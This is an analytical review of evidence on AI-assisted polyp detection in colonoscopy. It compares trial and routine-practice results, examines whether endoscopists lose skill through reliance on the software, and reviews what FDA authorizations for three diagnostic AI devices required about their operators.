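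In *Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Colonoscopy in Real-World Clinical Practice*, Wei, Fay and colleagues (2024) combined 12 non-randomized studies of ordinary use, with 11,660 patients in total. ADR was almost the same with CADe (36.3%) as without it (35.8%). Yet the pooled risk ratio was 1.13, a relative increase of 13%, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data) of 1.01 to 1.28.

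The two results differ because they weight the studies differently. A single Israeli centre, where ADR was lower with CADe (30.3%) than without (35.2%), supplied more than a third of the patients and so has the most influence on the simple percentages. The risk ratio averages the change within each study and gives small studies more influence relative to their size.

Wei and colleagues attribute the gain to the six prospective studies, because the six retrospective ones showed no significant effect. But the risk ratios were similar, at 1.15 and 1.12, so the two groups differed mainly in how precise their estimates were. A bigger weakness is that most of the studies compared CADe with colonoscopies from an earlier period, when the patients or staff may have been different.

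Results from trials and routine practice differ most for Medtronic's GI Genius. It raised ADR by 15% in randomized trials (interval 8 to 22%), according to *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps*. In the four published studies of its routine use, Wei and colleagues found a risk ratio of 0.96 (0.85 to 1.07), which suggests no gain.

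Other studies of routine practice were more favourable. Ham, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared matched patients at a Korean hospital and found a higher ADR with AI (*Artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy improves adenoma detection rates in routine colonoscopy practice*). At a rural American centre, the combined ADR of a family doctor and two general surgeons rose from 30.1% to 35.8% after they started using CADe (*A retrospective cohort study evaluating the impact of computer-aided detection*).

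### Three months at Stanford

One of the four GI Genius studies has been particularly influential because it was a pragmatic trial, meaning one run under ordinary working conditions with ordinary staff. For *Computer-aided Detection of Polyps Does Not Improve Colonoscopist Performance* (2023), Ladabaum, Shepard and colleagues installed the software in Stanford's largest outpatient endoscopy unit from February to May 2022. They provided the usual training and taped small reminders to the monitors, but left each endoscopist free to switch the software on or off. The endoscopists did not know what the researchers expected to find. They used the software in 97% of eligible colonoscopies.

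The analysis compared 619 screening and follow-up colonoscopies by 24 endoscopists with 619 from before the software arrived, matched by endoscopist. ADR was 41.8% before CADe and 40.1% with it. Adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.89 to 0.78. Neither change was statistically significant.

Detection can drift for reasons unrelated to the software, so Ladabaum and colleagues also looked at five Stanford units that did not have it. They compared the odds of finding an adenoma, which are the number of patients with one found divided by the number without:

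odds ratio = change in odds at the CADe unit / change in odds at the other units

The odds ratio was 1.14, with an interval of 0.83 to 1.56. A ratio above 1 favours CADe, even though ADR fell. The odds dropped by about 7% at the CADe unit, so a ratio of 1.14 implies that they dropped by roughly 18% elsewhere, after adjustment for the patients' age and sex and the reason for the colonoscopy. The best estimate from Stanford is therefore a small benefit, but it is very uncertain.

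Ladabaum and colleagues nevertheless say their results contrast sharply with those of the randomized trials. CADe clearly recognizes polyps, so they looked for something in the endoscopists' behaviour that might have cancelled the gain. Some endoscopists may have dismissed correct alerts, or ignored a suspicious spot because the software had not marked it. The researchers worried most that endoscopists may have unconsciously exposed less of the mucosa because they felt that the software guaranteed a good examination. They did not measure exposure, so this was only a hypothesis.

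### Asking the endoscopists

In *Exploring human–artificial intelligence interactions in a negative pragmatic trial*, Watkins, Ladabaum and colleagues (2024) asked the trial's 24 endoscopists this question. Twenty-two answered a survey before they learned the result, 21 answered another afterwards, and 11 also gave interviews.

Distrust of the software can't explain the result. Before seeing the data, 72% of the endoscopists wanted CADe for all their colonoscopies, and 38% thought it had improved their detection rates. Only two thought it had found a meaningful number of polyps they had missed. Forty-eight percent said it had made them concentrate on exposing the bowel wall better, the opposite of what Ladabaum and colleagues feared.

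After the researchers revealed the result, 62% of the 21 respondents agreed that CADe might not have found many extra polyps. A third thought alerts might have appeared so often that people ignored them, and more than half had turned off the sound. Six agreed that CADe might have made endoscopists less careful about exposing the lining of the colon, while 12 disagreed.

Endoscopists in the top third by ADR agreed most with the exposure hypothesis. They averaged 3.4 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.4 for the bottom third and 1.5 for the middle third (P = 0.023). With about seven people in each group and six statements to compare, this pattern could easily be due to chance. The statement was also about endoscopists in general, so those who agreed may have been thinking of their colleagues.

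Watkins and colleagues found no single explanation for the result, and such a survey probably could not have provided one. The average endoscopist contributed about 26 colonoscopies in the CADe period. If the software had raised ADR by five percentage points, each endoscopist would have found adenomas in about one extra patient in three months, a difference nobody could notice from experience.

### The veterans' study

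A much larger study of the same product found a clear gain. The US Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals and clinics for former members of the armed forces, could not afford GI Genius for every site in 2022. Dominitz and colleagues used the partial rollout to compare 42 facilities that received it with 97 that had not yet received it. The data cover 334,200 colonoscopies performed before and after the devices arrived.

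ADR rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the facilities with CADe and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others. The net gain was therefore 4.9 percentage points, or about 10% in relative terms. After adjustment, the odds ratio was 1.22 (1.15 to 1.28).

This is the effect of having the software available, because the researchers had no record of whether endoscopists used it in a given colonoscopy. *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, in GI & Hepatology News, reports that about three-quarters of 124 surveyed users said they switched it on for more than 80% of screening and follow-up examinations. If endoscopists used it in 80% of all colonoscopies, and it had no effect when switched off, the gain where it was on would be about six points.

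Most users liked the software, although half thought it gave too many false alarms. Their impressions of its effect were again unreliable. Calafiore (2026) reports in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* that 40% saw no effect on their own ADR and 46% saw a slight improvement.

Accounts differ on how the facilities were chosen. The published abstract and the study's registry entry, reproduced in MedPath's *Computer Assisted Detection of Neoplasia During Colonoscopy Evaluation*, both describe random selection. The registry entry also excludes any centre that obtained devices in another way. But a summary of a presentation by Dominitz describes giving priority to sites with a low ADR and aiming for wide geographic coverage. The accounts may refer to different batches of devices, or the random draw may have favoured some sites.

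Giving weak sites priority could exaggerate the benefit, because a site that has had an unusually poor year tends to improve the next year with or without new software. However, the CADe sites started only 1.1 points below the others. Catching up would account for 1.1 of the 4.9 points gained, so the choice of sites is unlikely to explain most of the gain.

The study had no data on polyp size or on advanced precancerous growths. The rate of cancers detected did not differ significantly, and CADe did not help endoscopists find more sessile serrated lesions, a flat type of polyp that can also become cancer. According to Calafiore, a large European trial under way should show whether CADe reduces bowel cancer and deaths from it.

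Some randomized trials found the reverse pattern. In *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting*, experienced endoscopists at university and other hospitals did not find significantly more adenomas with CADe, but they found 58% more serrated lesions per colonoscopy. Less thorough exposure of the bowel lining does not readily explain either pattern, because an endoscopist who leaves part of the bowel unseen should miss both types of lesion.

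### How much could be chance

The Stanford and veterans' results are compatible. With a starting ADR of 41.8%, Stanford's interval runs from a loss of about 4.5 percentage points to a gain of 11. The veterans' odds ratio of 1.22 would mean a gain of about five points at Stanford, well inside that interval.

The interval for the Stanford result includes the average effect in the 21 trials, which corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.40, but excludes a gain as large as the 14.4 points that Repici and colleagues reported in one of the earliest trials of GI Genius. The Stanford result is therefore good evidence against the most impressive trial result but weak evidence against a moderate benefit.

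A German trial has the same size problem. Lux, Saßmannshausen and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, randomly assigned patients at five practices to colonoscopy with or without EndoMind, a detector the team had developed. The ten endoscopists all had more than ten years' experience. Among 914 patients, ADR was 34.5% with the software and 32.9% without, a difference of 1.6 percentage points with an interval of −4.5 to 7.7.

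Lux and colleagues planned the trial to detect a gain of nine points, because the early trials had found gains of about that size or more. They calculate that confirming the small effect they observed would take over 6,000 patients per group. Another randomized trial, in the abstract collection *Late‐breaking trials in IBD*, included 1,373 people whose endoscopists already had a high ADR, and also found no significant gain.

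The table puts these results on the same scale. The odds ratios for the pooled trials and the German trial come from their published percentages.

| Study | Comparison | ADR without CADe | ADR with CADe | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 pooled trials | Randomized patients | 35.9% | 44.0% | about 1.40 |
| Ladabaum and colleagues | Before and after, with control units | 41.8% | 40.1% | 1.14 (0.83–1.56) |
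| Dominitz and colleagues | Before and after, with control facilities | 50.7% | 54.9% | 1.22 (1.15–1.28) |
| Lux and colleagues | Randomized patients | 32.9% | 34.5% | about 1.07 (0.82–1.41) |
| Trial in *Late‐breaking trials in IBD* | Randomized patients | 53.9% | 54.7% | 1.04 (0.83–1.30) |

All four individual studies are consistent with an odds ratio of about 1.2, so chance can explain much of the disagreement among them. It probably can't explain the whole gap between routine practice and the pooled trials, because the veterans' interval is narrow and lies well below 1.40. The gap is smaller for GI Genius alone, with a relative gain of about 10% among the veterans and 15% in the trials.

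### Whether skilled endoscopists had less to gain

Several Stanford endoscopists suggested that their group was already too good for CADe to help much. The studies provide better data on this explanation than on any other except chance. If it were right, endoscopists who started with a low ADR should have gained more.

At Stanford, Ladabaum and colleagues divided the endoscopists into thirds by their ADR over the previous year, and CADe did not substantially narrow the differences between the groups. With only about eight endoscopists in each third, the study could have missed a moderate effect. The veterans' study had far more data and divided endoscopists into fifths. Every group improved to a similar extent, including those whose ADR had started above 65%, although Dominitz had expected the weakest to benefit most.

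CADe still helped many of the weaker endoscopists reach an accepted standard. Among those who began with an ADR below 40%, 55% reached that level at the CADe facilities, compared with 20% at the others. A before-and-after comparison of low performers needs a control group because some improve without the software.

Altal, Jadallah and colleagues (2026) pooled randomized trials in *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*. They found that CADe helps beginners too, but this alone doesn't show that beginners gain more than experts. In the German practices, endoscopists with a low ADR gained 5.9 points and the others gained 0.9, but the interval for the low group ran from −7.9 to 19.3.

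The best evidence for a ceiling comes from trials in which detection was already very thorough. The Lynch syndrome trial at expert centres found no significant benefit, and the high-ADR trial in the table found almost no difference. But the high-ADR trial's interval includes the gain that the veterans' study found at a similar starting ADR.

A high ADR is also an imperfect sign of skill. Veterans are mostly men, who have more adenomas than women, so an endoscopist can reach 50% among veterans with less thorough inspection than in other groups. An ADR of 50% may therefore leave much more room for improvement at one hospital than at another.

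### Trial conditions

Endoscopists in a colonoscopy trial know whether CADe is on, because they can see the boxes it draws. Watkins and colleagues add that experienced endoscopists who co-authored the trials often did the colonoscopies. They knew what the trial was testing and may have wanted the software to succeed.

Lux and colleagues cite an earlier study in which ADR and withdrawal time both rose once endoscopists knew someone was timing them. This extra care would not by itself exaggerate the benefit of CADe, because it would raise detection in both groups. The comparison becomes unfair only if endoscopists try harder with the software on than off. None of these studies measured this difference.

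Several randomized trials outside the usual academic centres also found small gains, which is some indirect evidence that the setting matters. In a trial in US community practice, endoscopists found 0.73 adenomas per colonoscopy with CADe and 0.67 without, a difference that was not significant, according to The Hospitalist. *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting* cites another study, by Karsenti and colleagues at a single non-university centre, in which ADR was 37.5% with CADe and 33.7% without. The German practices saw a gain of 1.6 points. These ADR gains are closer to the veterans' 4.9 points than to the 8.1 points in the pooled trials, even though the German trial was randomized.

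So the division between trials and routine use is partly misleading. Ordinary clinics seem to gain a few percentage points whether or not researchers randomize the patients. Gains were much larger in some early trials, possibly because their endoscopists were unusually motivated. Selective publication may also have inflated the average. Lux and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 43 trials whose authors rated the certainty of the evidence as very low, partly because trials with disappointing results may have gone unpublished.

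### Whether exposure changed

None of these studies measured how much of the bowel wall the endoscopists exposed. Withdrawal time did not change at Stanford, in the German practices or in the subset of over 13,000 veterans' colonoscopies for which it was available. In the Wuhan speed-monitor trial, endoscopists did not withdraw faster with CADe either. These results make an obvious decline in effort unlikely, but not a subtler one.

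By the break-even formula, exposure would have had to fall by about 13%, for example from 80% to 70% of polyps, to cancel a 15% improvement in noticing polyps. That is a large drop for a group in which nearly half thought they were exposing the bowel better.

The German trial contains a more suggestive pattern. The total number of adenomas was almost the same in the two groups, 261 with the software and 264 without, but their sizes differed:

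| Adenoma size | Without the software | With the software |
|---|---|---|
| Under 6 mm | 162 | 193 |
| 6 to 9 mm | 63 | 46 |
| 10 mm or more | 35 | 20 |
| Unknown | 4 | 2 |

Endoscopists using the software also found fewer adenomas in the caecum and the right side of the bowel (133 compared with 160) and more on the left (107 compared with 82). This pattern would be expected if CADe helped them notice small polyps while they exposed less of the bowel, since large polyps are hard to overlook once visible and the right side is the hardest to inspect. Results from the high-ADR trial pointed in the same direction, with advanced adenomas found in 5.5% of patients with CADe and 7.6% without.

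Neither trial shows that exposure fell. Neither the difference in advanced adenomas nor the overall difference in where the German endoscopists found adenomas was significant. Patients with more large adenomas may have ended up in the group without the software by chance. One patient can also have several adenomas, so the counts are less certain than they look. Across the randomized trials up to early 2024, the rate of advanced growths was no different with CADe, according to ACP's *AI-assisted colonoscopy does not improve detection of advanced neoplasias* (2024). If endoscopists in trials often exposed the colon less carefully when using CADe, that rate should have fallen, unless CADe also helped them notice enough advanced growths to compensate.

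Watkins and colleagues suspect that in the successful trials, endoscopists using CADe both exposed more of the bowel and noticed more of what they saw. If so, CADe itself would account for only part of the increase in adenomas found, and a clinic that installed it without the same attention to technique would get a smaller gain.

Researchers could test both versions by recording colonoscopies with and without CADe and scoring the exposure afterwards. Their score would have to ignore repeated views of the same area, which Li and colleagues' exposure score counts.

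## Whether using AI weakens the operator's own skill

When a hospital tests CADe at installation, it measures how well the software works with endoscopists who learned to inspect the bowel without it. If months of use change how they inspect the bowel, the results may no longer apply, even though the software is the same.

Endoscopists might lose recognition skill and miss more of the polyps on the screen when no box marks them. They might also lose exposure technique, the practised ability to open folds and look behind them. Or they might keep both skills but make less effort while the software is on, as the Stanford researchers suspected.

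The consequences differ. For example, the hypothetical endoscopist described earlier exposes 80% of polyps and notices 75% of those without CADe, or 95% with it.

| Change after months of use | Polyps found without CADe | Polyps found with CADe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 76% |
| Unaided noticing falls from 75% to 65% | 52% | 76% |
| Exposure falls from 80% to 70% | 52.5% | 66.5% |
| Exposure falls to 70%, but only while CADe is on | 60% | 66.5% |

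Testing operators without CADe gives almost the same result whether their recognition or their exposure has weakened, although only weaker exposure harms patients while the software is running. The test also misses any drop in effort that occurs only when the software is on. Weaker recognition matters mostly when the software is unavailable, for example after a cyberattack, as the computer scientist Catherine Menon notes in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* (2025).

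### A lower detection rate in Poland

The main evidence for deskilling, the loss of a skill through reliance on automation, comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). The study covered four Polish centres that introduced CADe in late 2021 as part of a randomized trial. The software switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so endoscopists worked with it only on some days. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years' experience on average.

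The researchers compared 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The adenoma detection rate (ADR) fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (interval 1.6 to 10.5). The adjusted odds ratio was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89).

On days when the software was on, ADR was 25.3%, also below the original 28.4%. Weaker recognition alone can't easily explain this, because CADe should compensate for it. In a trial that Budzyń and colleagues cite, the same product raised ADR by about 20% in relative terms, which would have taken the original rate to about 34%. The software may have worked less well in Poland. Otherwise, something such as less thorough exposure or a change in the patients lowered detection whether or not the software was on.

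The patients changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to see people from the waiting list. Diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by the Science Media Centre, suggests that the heavier workload could have tired the endoscopists or left them less time. But if the extra patients mostly filled slots that screening had left empty, the total workload may have risen much less than the number of diagnostic colonoscopies did.

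A difference between the patients is harder to rule out. The later patients were slightly younger, which tends to lower ADR, but more of them were men, which tends to raise it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for both, but they didn't know the reason for the colonoscopy in 35% of the earlier patients and 40% of the later ones, so they could not fully adjust for it. The study also compared autumn with winter, and it had no control centre without AI to show whether detection would have fallen anyway.

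Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that it is unclear from the paper whether all the later patients without AI had been randomized to that group. If staff had moved patients who were likely to have polyps to days when AI was used, ADR on the other days would have fallen without any loss of skill. This can't be the whole explanation, because ADR across all 1,382 later patients, with and without AI, was only 24.0%.

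The drop also varied by centre. ADR fell by 12.1 and 8.4 points at the two centres that started highest, but by only about 4 and 1 points at the others. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that the large falls could partly be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by ones closer to average.

Two letters to the journal instead discussed how AI might have changed the endoscopists' behaviour. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), which has the same title as the study, describes "skill reallocation". Endoscopists who trust the software to spot polyps might concentrate less on watching each frame and more on exposing the whole bowel wall. This would be sensible, but the Polish results give it little support. If endoscopists had exposed more of the bowel with AI,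 ADR on the AI days should have been higher than before, but it was lower.

Levartovsky and Kopylov fear that endoscopists stop searching and wait for the software to mark something. They cite an experiment in which people's eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when they used CADe. According to Zhou, that experiment used video sequences, so it concerns how people look at the picture, not how they steer the endoscope. The Polish study can't settle the matter either, because it has no data on withdrawal time or exposure.

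In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori call their study hypothesis-generating and ask for trials to determine whether the effect is real. They also suggest that deskilling may have weakened the control groups in randomized trials of CADe, making CADe look more beneficial than it is. In Poland, for example, comparing days with and without AI after its introduction would show a gain of 2.9 percentage points with AI, although both rates were lower than the rate before AI was introduced.

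Zhou considers this hypothesis hard to support without checking whether the endoscopists in each trial's control group had used AI. The veterans' study largely avoids this problem because its comparison facilities had not yet received the devices. It still found a gain, but a smaller one than the pooled trials did, which would be expected if the hypothesis were partly right.

Osmani doubts that clinicians with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead. A habit that depends on the software might disappear once the software is gone.

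### After the software is taken away

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics before they had CADe, while they used it and after it was removed. The trial ran from November 2021 to June 2025 and included 5,013 colonoscopies. The table shows the share of these in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

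| Endoscopists | Before CADe | With CADe | After removal | Odds ratio, after removal against before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced (100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |
| 6 experienced (over 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) |

CADe clearly helped the inexperienced endoscopists while it was on (adjusted odds ratio 1.43, 1.11 to 1.84). After it was removed, their detection rate was still 4.4 points above the starting level, but the odds ratio of 1.03 indicates almost no lasting gain.

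The two figures differ mainly because three of the seven inexperienced endoscopists, who had started with fairly low rates, did only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies after CADe was removed. The other four did 420 of the 476 colonoscopies in that period, and their combined rate was 37.5% before CADe, 44.5% with it and 38.8% afterwards. The odds ratio is the better guide because it accounts for differences between endoscopists.

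Even this result is hard to interpret, because the inexperienced endoscopists may have improved with practice. Their last phase came an average of about 17 months after their first, and improvement over that time could have offset a small loss of skill, leaving the rate unchanged. Pedersen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which trainees' ADR stopped rising after 300 colonoscopies, so there may have been little improvement to offset a loss. Their own analysis found no significant effect of time, but every endoscopist went through the phases in the same order, so the effect of time is hard to separate from that of exposure to AI.

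The experienced endoscopists' detection did not change significantly in any phase, including while they used CADe, so they may have relied on it too little to lose any skill.

The outcome also differs from the Polish study's. The Norwegian quality registry uses polyps of at least 5 mm because this measure doesn't require a laboratory result. But endoscopists have to estimate the size, and Pedersen and colleagues suspect that beginners overestimate it. The extra polyps found with CADe are mostly smaller, so the trial could have missed a decline in endoscopists' ability to notice those.

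The Polish and Norwegian results could both be right if the loss affects only small polyps. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), but the interval includes a rise or fall of about half.

### Three years with and without AI

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues, covers a longer period. They followed colonoscopies at one centre from 2021 to 2023, with CADe in half of the endoscopy rooms, and matched 2,356 patients examined with CADe to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. The study involved 53 endoscopists, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026).

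The researchers tracked detection with a cumulative sum, or CUSUM. In its simplest form, this is a running total of the difference between what an endoscopist finds and what one would expect:

Sₙ = Σ (xᵢ − p)

Here xᵢ is 1 if colonoscopy i finds an adenoma and 0 if it doesn't, and p is the expected rate. The line rises as long as the endoscopist's ADR stays above p, and a decline in ADR lowers its slope. If p is 25%, a fall in ADR from 40% to 34% would leave the line still rising, but less steeply.

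Endoscopists whose ADR was at least 25% before CADe maintained a higher ADR in colonoscopies without it, and their curves became steeper. Those who started below 25% showed no significant change without CADe, and neither group declined. But every endoscopist worked where CADe was in use, so the study can't show whether the higher-ADR group would have improved just as much without it.

The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls the result reassuring, but notes that the study excluded beginners and that some of its authors developed the CADe system. The editorial also says the Polish drop was greatest among less experienced endoscopists, which is misleading because all 19 were highly experienced.

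Henry and East drew a more worrying conclusion from the same data in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026). Endoscopists found significantly more large adenomas, severe precancerous changes and invasive cancers in patients examined without CADe. Henry and East suggest that CADe distracts endoscopists with trivial lesions. This would be a problem with inspection while the software is on, and it could occur without any loss of skill.

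*Reply to Henry and East*, by Okumura's group, reports rates of 4.6% without CADe and 3.0% with it for severe precancerous changes, and 1.8% and 0.7% for invasive cancers. These percentages seem to be shares of the lesions found rather than of the patients, because the 79 severe precancerous lesions counted without CADe would be 3.4% of 2,356 patients. If so, part of the difference arises because CADe finds many more small lesions, which lowers the share that are dangerous.

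The counts for severe precancerous changes were 79 without CADe and 72 with it, which is almost no difference. For cancers they were 31 and 16, a gap less likely to be due to chance. The cancers averaged about 2 cm across, so Okumura's group thinks the endoscopists would hardly have needed CADe to see them, and attributes the gap to unmeasured differences between the patients. That is plausible because the patients were not randomized, but another possibility is poorer exposure with the software, as in the German trial.

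### Why the studies disagree

The table compares the results for colonoscopies without AI.

| Study | Endoscopists | Colonoscopies without AI | Timing | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | 19, all experienced | 795 before, 648 after | First months of use, on days with AI off | Any adenoma | Odds ratio 0.69 (0.53–0.89) |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 7 inexperienced | 678 before, 476 after | After AI was removed | Polyp of 5 mm or more | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |
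| Pedersen and colleagues | 6 experienced | 1,075 before, 1,045 after | After AI was removed | Polyp of 5 mm or more | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) |
| Okumura and colleagues | 53, no novices | 2,356 over three years | In rooms without AI | Any adenoma | No decline |

The Norwegian trial was large enough to find a big effect but not a small one. If detection had fallen by six percentage points, as in Poland, the trial would have had roughly a 90% chance of finding a significant drop among the experienced endoscopists and a 60% chance among the inexperienced ones. These estimates treat the colonoscopies as independent. The trial's confidence intervals do not rule out a lasting loss of about five points in either group. The Polish study was smaller but still found a significant drop. Its main weakness is that it compared two periods, a problem that a larger sample would not fix.

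Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, whereas the endoscopists in their own study had stopped. They suggest that deskilling may be temporary and fade once endoscopists stop using the software. This would reconcile the two studies, but the Japanese endoscopists also alternated between working with and without CADe, and their unaided detection did not decline. A brief dip in the first few months might not show up in a three-year curve. The change in patients is at least as good an explanation for the Polish result.

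In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) reviews how AI affects doctors' diagnostic performance and concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI does not establish how large or lasting the effects are. For colonoscopy, any permanent loss of skill among experienced endoscopists seems unlikely to be large, but a temporary change in habits is possible.

### Exposure technique and new trainees

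None of the three studies measured how much of the bowel wall the endoscopists exposed. In Norway, withdrawals took longer during the CADe phase in both groups, which is some evidence against reduced effort. But these times covered only colonoscopies without biopsies or polyp removal.

Researchers could also score exposure on recordings to help test whether AI use weakens skill, comparing endoscopists' unaided colonoscopies before and after months of AI use with those of colleagues who had never used it. The Northwestern University rating program could make this affordable if its ratings reflect exposure.

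People who learn with AI from the start may be affected differently, because they have no habits from working without it. The Norwegian endoscopists had all done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial, so even the inexperienced ones were not complete beginners.

Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, studied six endoscopists in Poland, three of whom had trained with CADe and three without. Training included at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. The researchers then examined each endoscopist's first 1,000 colonoscopies without AI. The adenoma detection rate (ADR) was 35.5% for those who had trained with CADe and 30.3% for the others. The CADe-trained endoscopists also found more sessile lesions (12.5% against 7.1%) and took about a minute longer to withdraw the scope, although withdrawal times were missing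 for 38% of patients. Orzeszko and colleagues think the CADe-trained endoscopists may have learned to inspect the bowel more carefully because they saw frequent alerts during training.

This result is less certain than 6,000 patients would usually make it, because the study compared only three trainees with three others. If endoscopists' true ADRs varied with a standard deviation of only five points, the averages of two random groups of three would differ by at least 5.3 points about one time in five. The study was also retrospective and did not randomly assign trainees to a method. It is still a reason not to assume that learning with AI produces weaker endoscopists. The randomized ultrasound trial by Kumar and colleagues also gives some evidence against that assumption, since doctors who had practised with guidance were faster when tested on a different device.

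Exposure may be harder to learn from CADe than recognition, because a trainee gets no alert for a polyp hidden behind a fold. Levartovsky and Kopylov want trainees to have regular sessions without AI. Recording those sessions would also show whether the trainees' exposure technique develops normally.

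## What a safety claim must say about operators

A safety claim is a statement that a system works well enough for a particular use under certain conditions. For diagnostic AI, some of the most detailed public examples are the summaries that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) writes when it authorizes a new type of device. Three of these summaries cover systems described earlier: Caption Guidance for heart ultrasound, IDx-DR for eye screening and GI Genius for colonoscopy. The FDA asked for quite different evidence about operators in each case.

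### Three authorizations

The FDA authorized Caption Guidance in February 2020 to help "medical professionals" capture ten standard heart views in adults. According to the decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *Caption Guidance*, these professionals could be trained sonographers or staff with no specialist training in heart ultrasound. Only qualified professionals may interpret the images. The label also makes users responsible for image quality, which is a difficult requirement for novices who rely on the software's quality meter to judge it.

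The eight nurses in the pivotal study, the main one behind the authorization, had five to six hours of teaching and practice over two days. The evidence on other novices comes from a human factors test, which checks whether the intended users can operate a device safely. Hospital doctors, trainee doctors, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and medical assistants had 1.5 hours of training and then tried to capture all ten views on a volunteer. They passed if the software automatically saved at least one view, and everyone passed. The FDA concluded that the professions performed consistently "given the same level of training", although the nurses in the pivotal study had received more than three times as much. Saving one view out of ten shows that people can work the software, but doesn't show that they can scan patients.

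The summary also describes a test of a second program, which estimates the ejection fraction, a measure of how well the heart pumps. The company ran it on scans of the same patients taken by nurses with guidance and by sonographers without it. The program returned an estimate for 85.1% of the sonographers' scans but only 65.5% of the nurses', so the nurses' scans left more than twice as many patients without an estimate. Estimates from the two sets differed by about four percentage points on average, and the FDA therefore wrote that the program performed similarly on both, but that comparison leaves out the scans that produced no estimate.

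When the FDA authorized IDx-DR in 2018, it had asked for more evidence about operators. Operators in the trial had to confirm that they had never photographed an eye, and their only training was a four-hour course. Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces unusually full figures on image capture: 65% of patients needed only one round of photographs, about a fifth needed three retries, and 24% needed drops to widen the pupil.

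Specialists independently graded the eyes of 38 patients for whom the software gave no result (33 elsewhere in the summary). Ten of the 38 had disease serious enough to refer. Among the patients with a result, the software found 173 of the 198 who had such disease, or 87.4%. Under the label's instructions, clinics should retest or refer patients without a result. If a clinic referred the other ten and they all attended, sensitivity would be 88.0%, almost five percentage points higher than the 83.2% it would be if the clinic sent them home.

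A smaller study tested operator dependence directly. Three operators using two cameras photographed 24 people ten times each, and 99.6% of the results agreed. That figure also covers only usable images, because the researchers left out five sets of photographs, all of the same person, that the software could not grade.

GI Genius followed in 2021. Its pivotal trial had six endoscopists, all with an adenoma detection rate (ADR) of 25 to 40%, at three Italian hospitals. According to the decision summary in Innolitics' *GI Genius*, the FDA did not know whether the results would have differed with more endoscopists, with American ones, or with ones whose ADR was outside that range. It was also uncertain whether long-term use would lead endoscopists to rely too much on the software.

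The FDA nevertheless thought the software was unlikely to make colonoscopy worse, since it assists with the standard examination and does not replace it. That reasoning holds only if endoscopists expose as much of the bowel wall as before, and the trial did not measure exposure as an outcome. In a separate test on recorded videos, the software marked 337 of 338 polyps, but this could not show whether the software changes exposure, because endoscopists had already found and removed all of those polyps.

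| Device | Operators in the main study | Training for the study | What the FDA's rule for this type of device requires about users |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR (2018) | People who had never photographed an eye, at 10 primary care sites | 4 hours | Data on how results vary with the user, a training programme, and a test of its effect on users |
| Caption Guidance (2020) | 8 nurses who had never scanned | 5 to 6 hours | Performance in a representative group of users, a training programme, and a test of its effect on users |
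| GI Genius (2021) | 6 practising endoscopists with an ADR of 25 to 40% | None described | A test that intended users can use the device safely and correctly, and a warning against overreliance |

Only the eye-screening rule explicitly requires data on how much results vary with the user. That requirement is still in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations.

### Endoscopists whose results did not count

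The pivotal trial of EndoVigilant, a competing detector, used the same ADR range as the GI Genius trial. To comply with FDA guidance, the company counted only endoscopists with a routine ADR of 25 to 40% in its main analysis, according to the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, *A Clinical Study To Measure The Effect Of Use Of Artificial Intelligence*. It could include other endoscopists only in a separate exploratory analysis.

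A restriction like this can exclude many of a hospital's endoscopists. In the veterans' study of GI Genius, the average ADR was about 50%, so a typical endoscopist there would have been excluded. A limit can be reasonable, because endoscopists who already find most adenomas have less room to improve, and including them may hide a benefit to everyone else. But GI Genius is authorized for endoscopists in general, including those with ADRs above or below the range tested.

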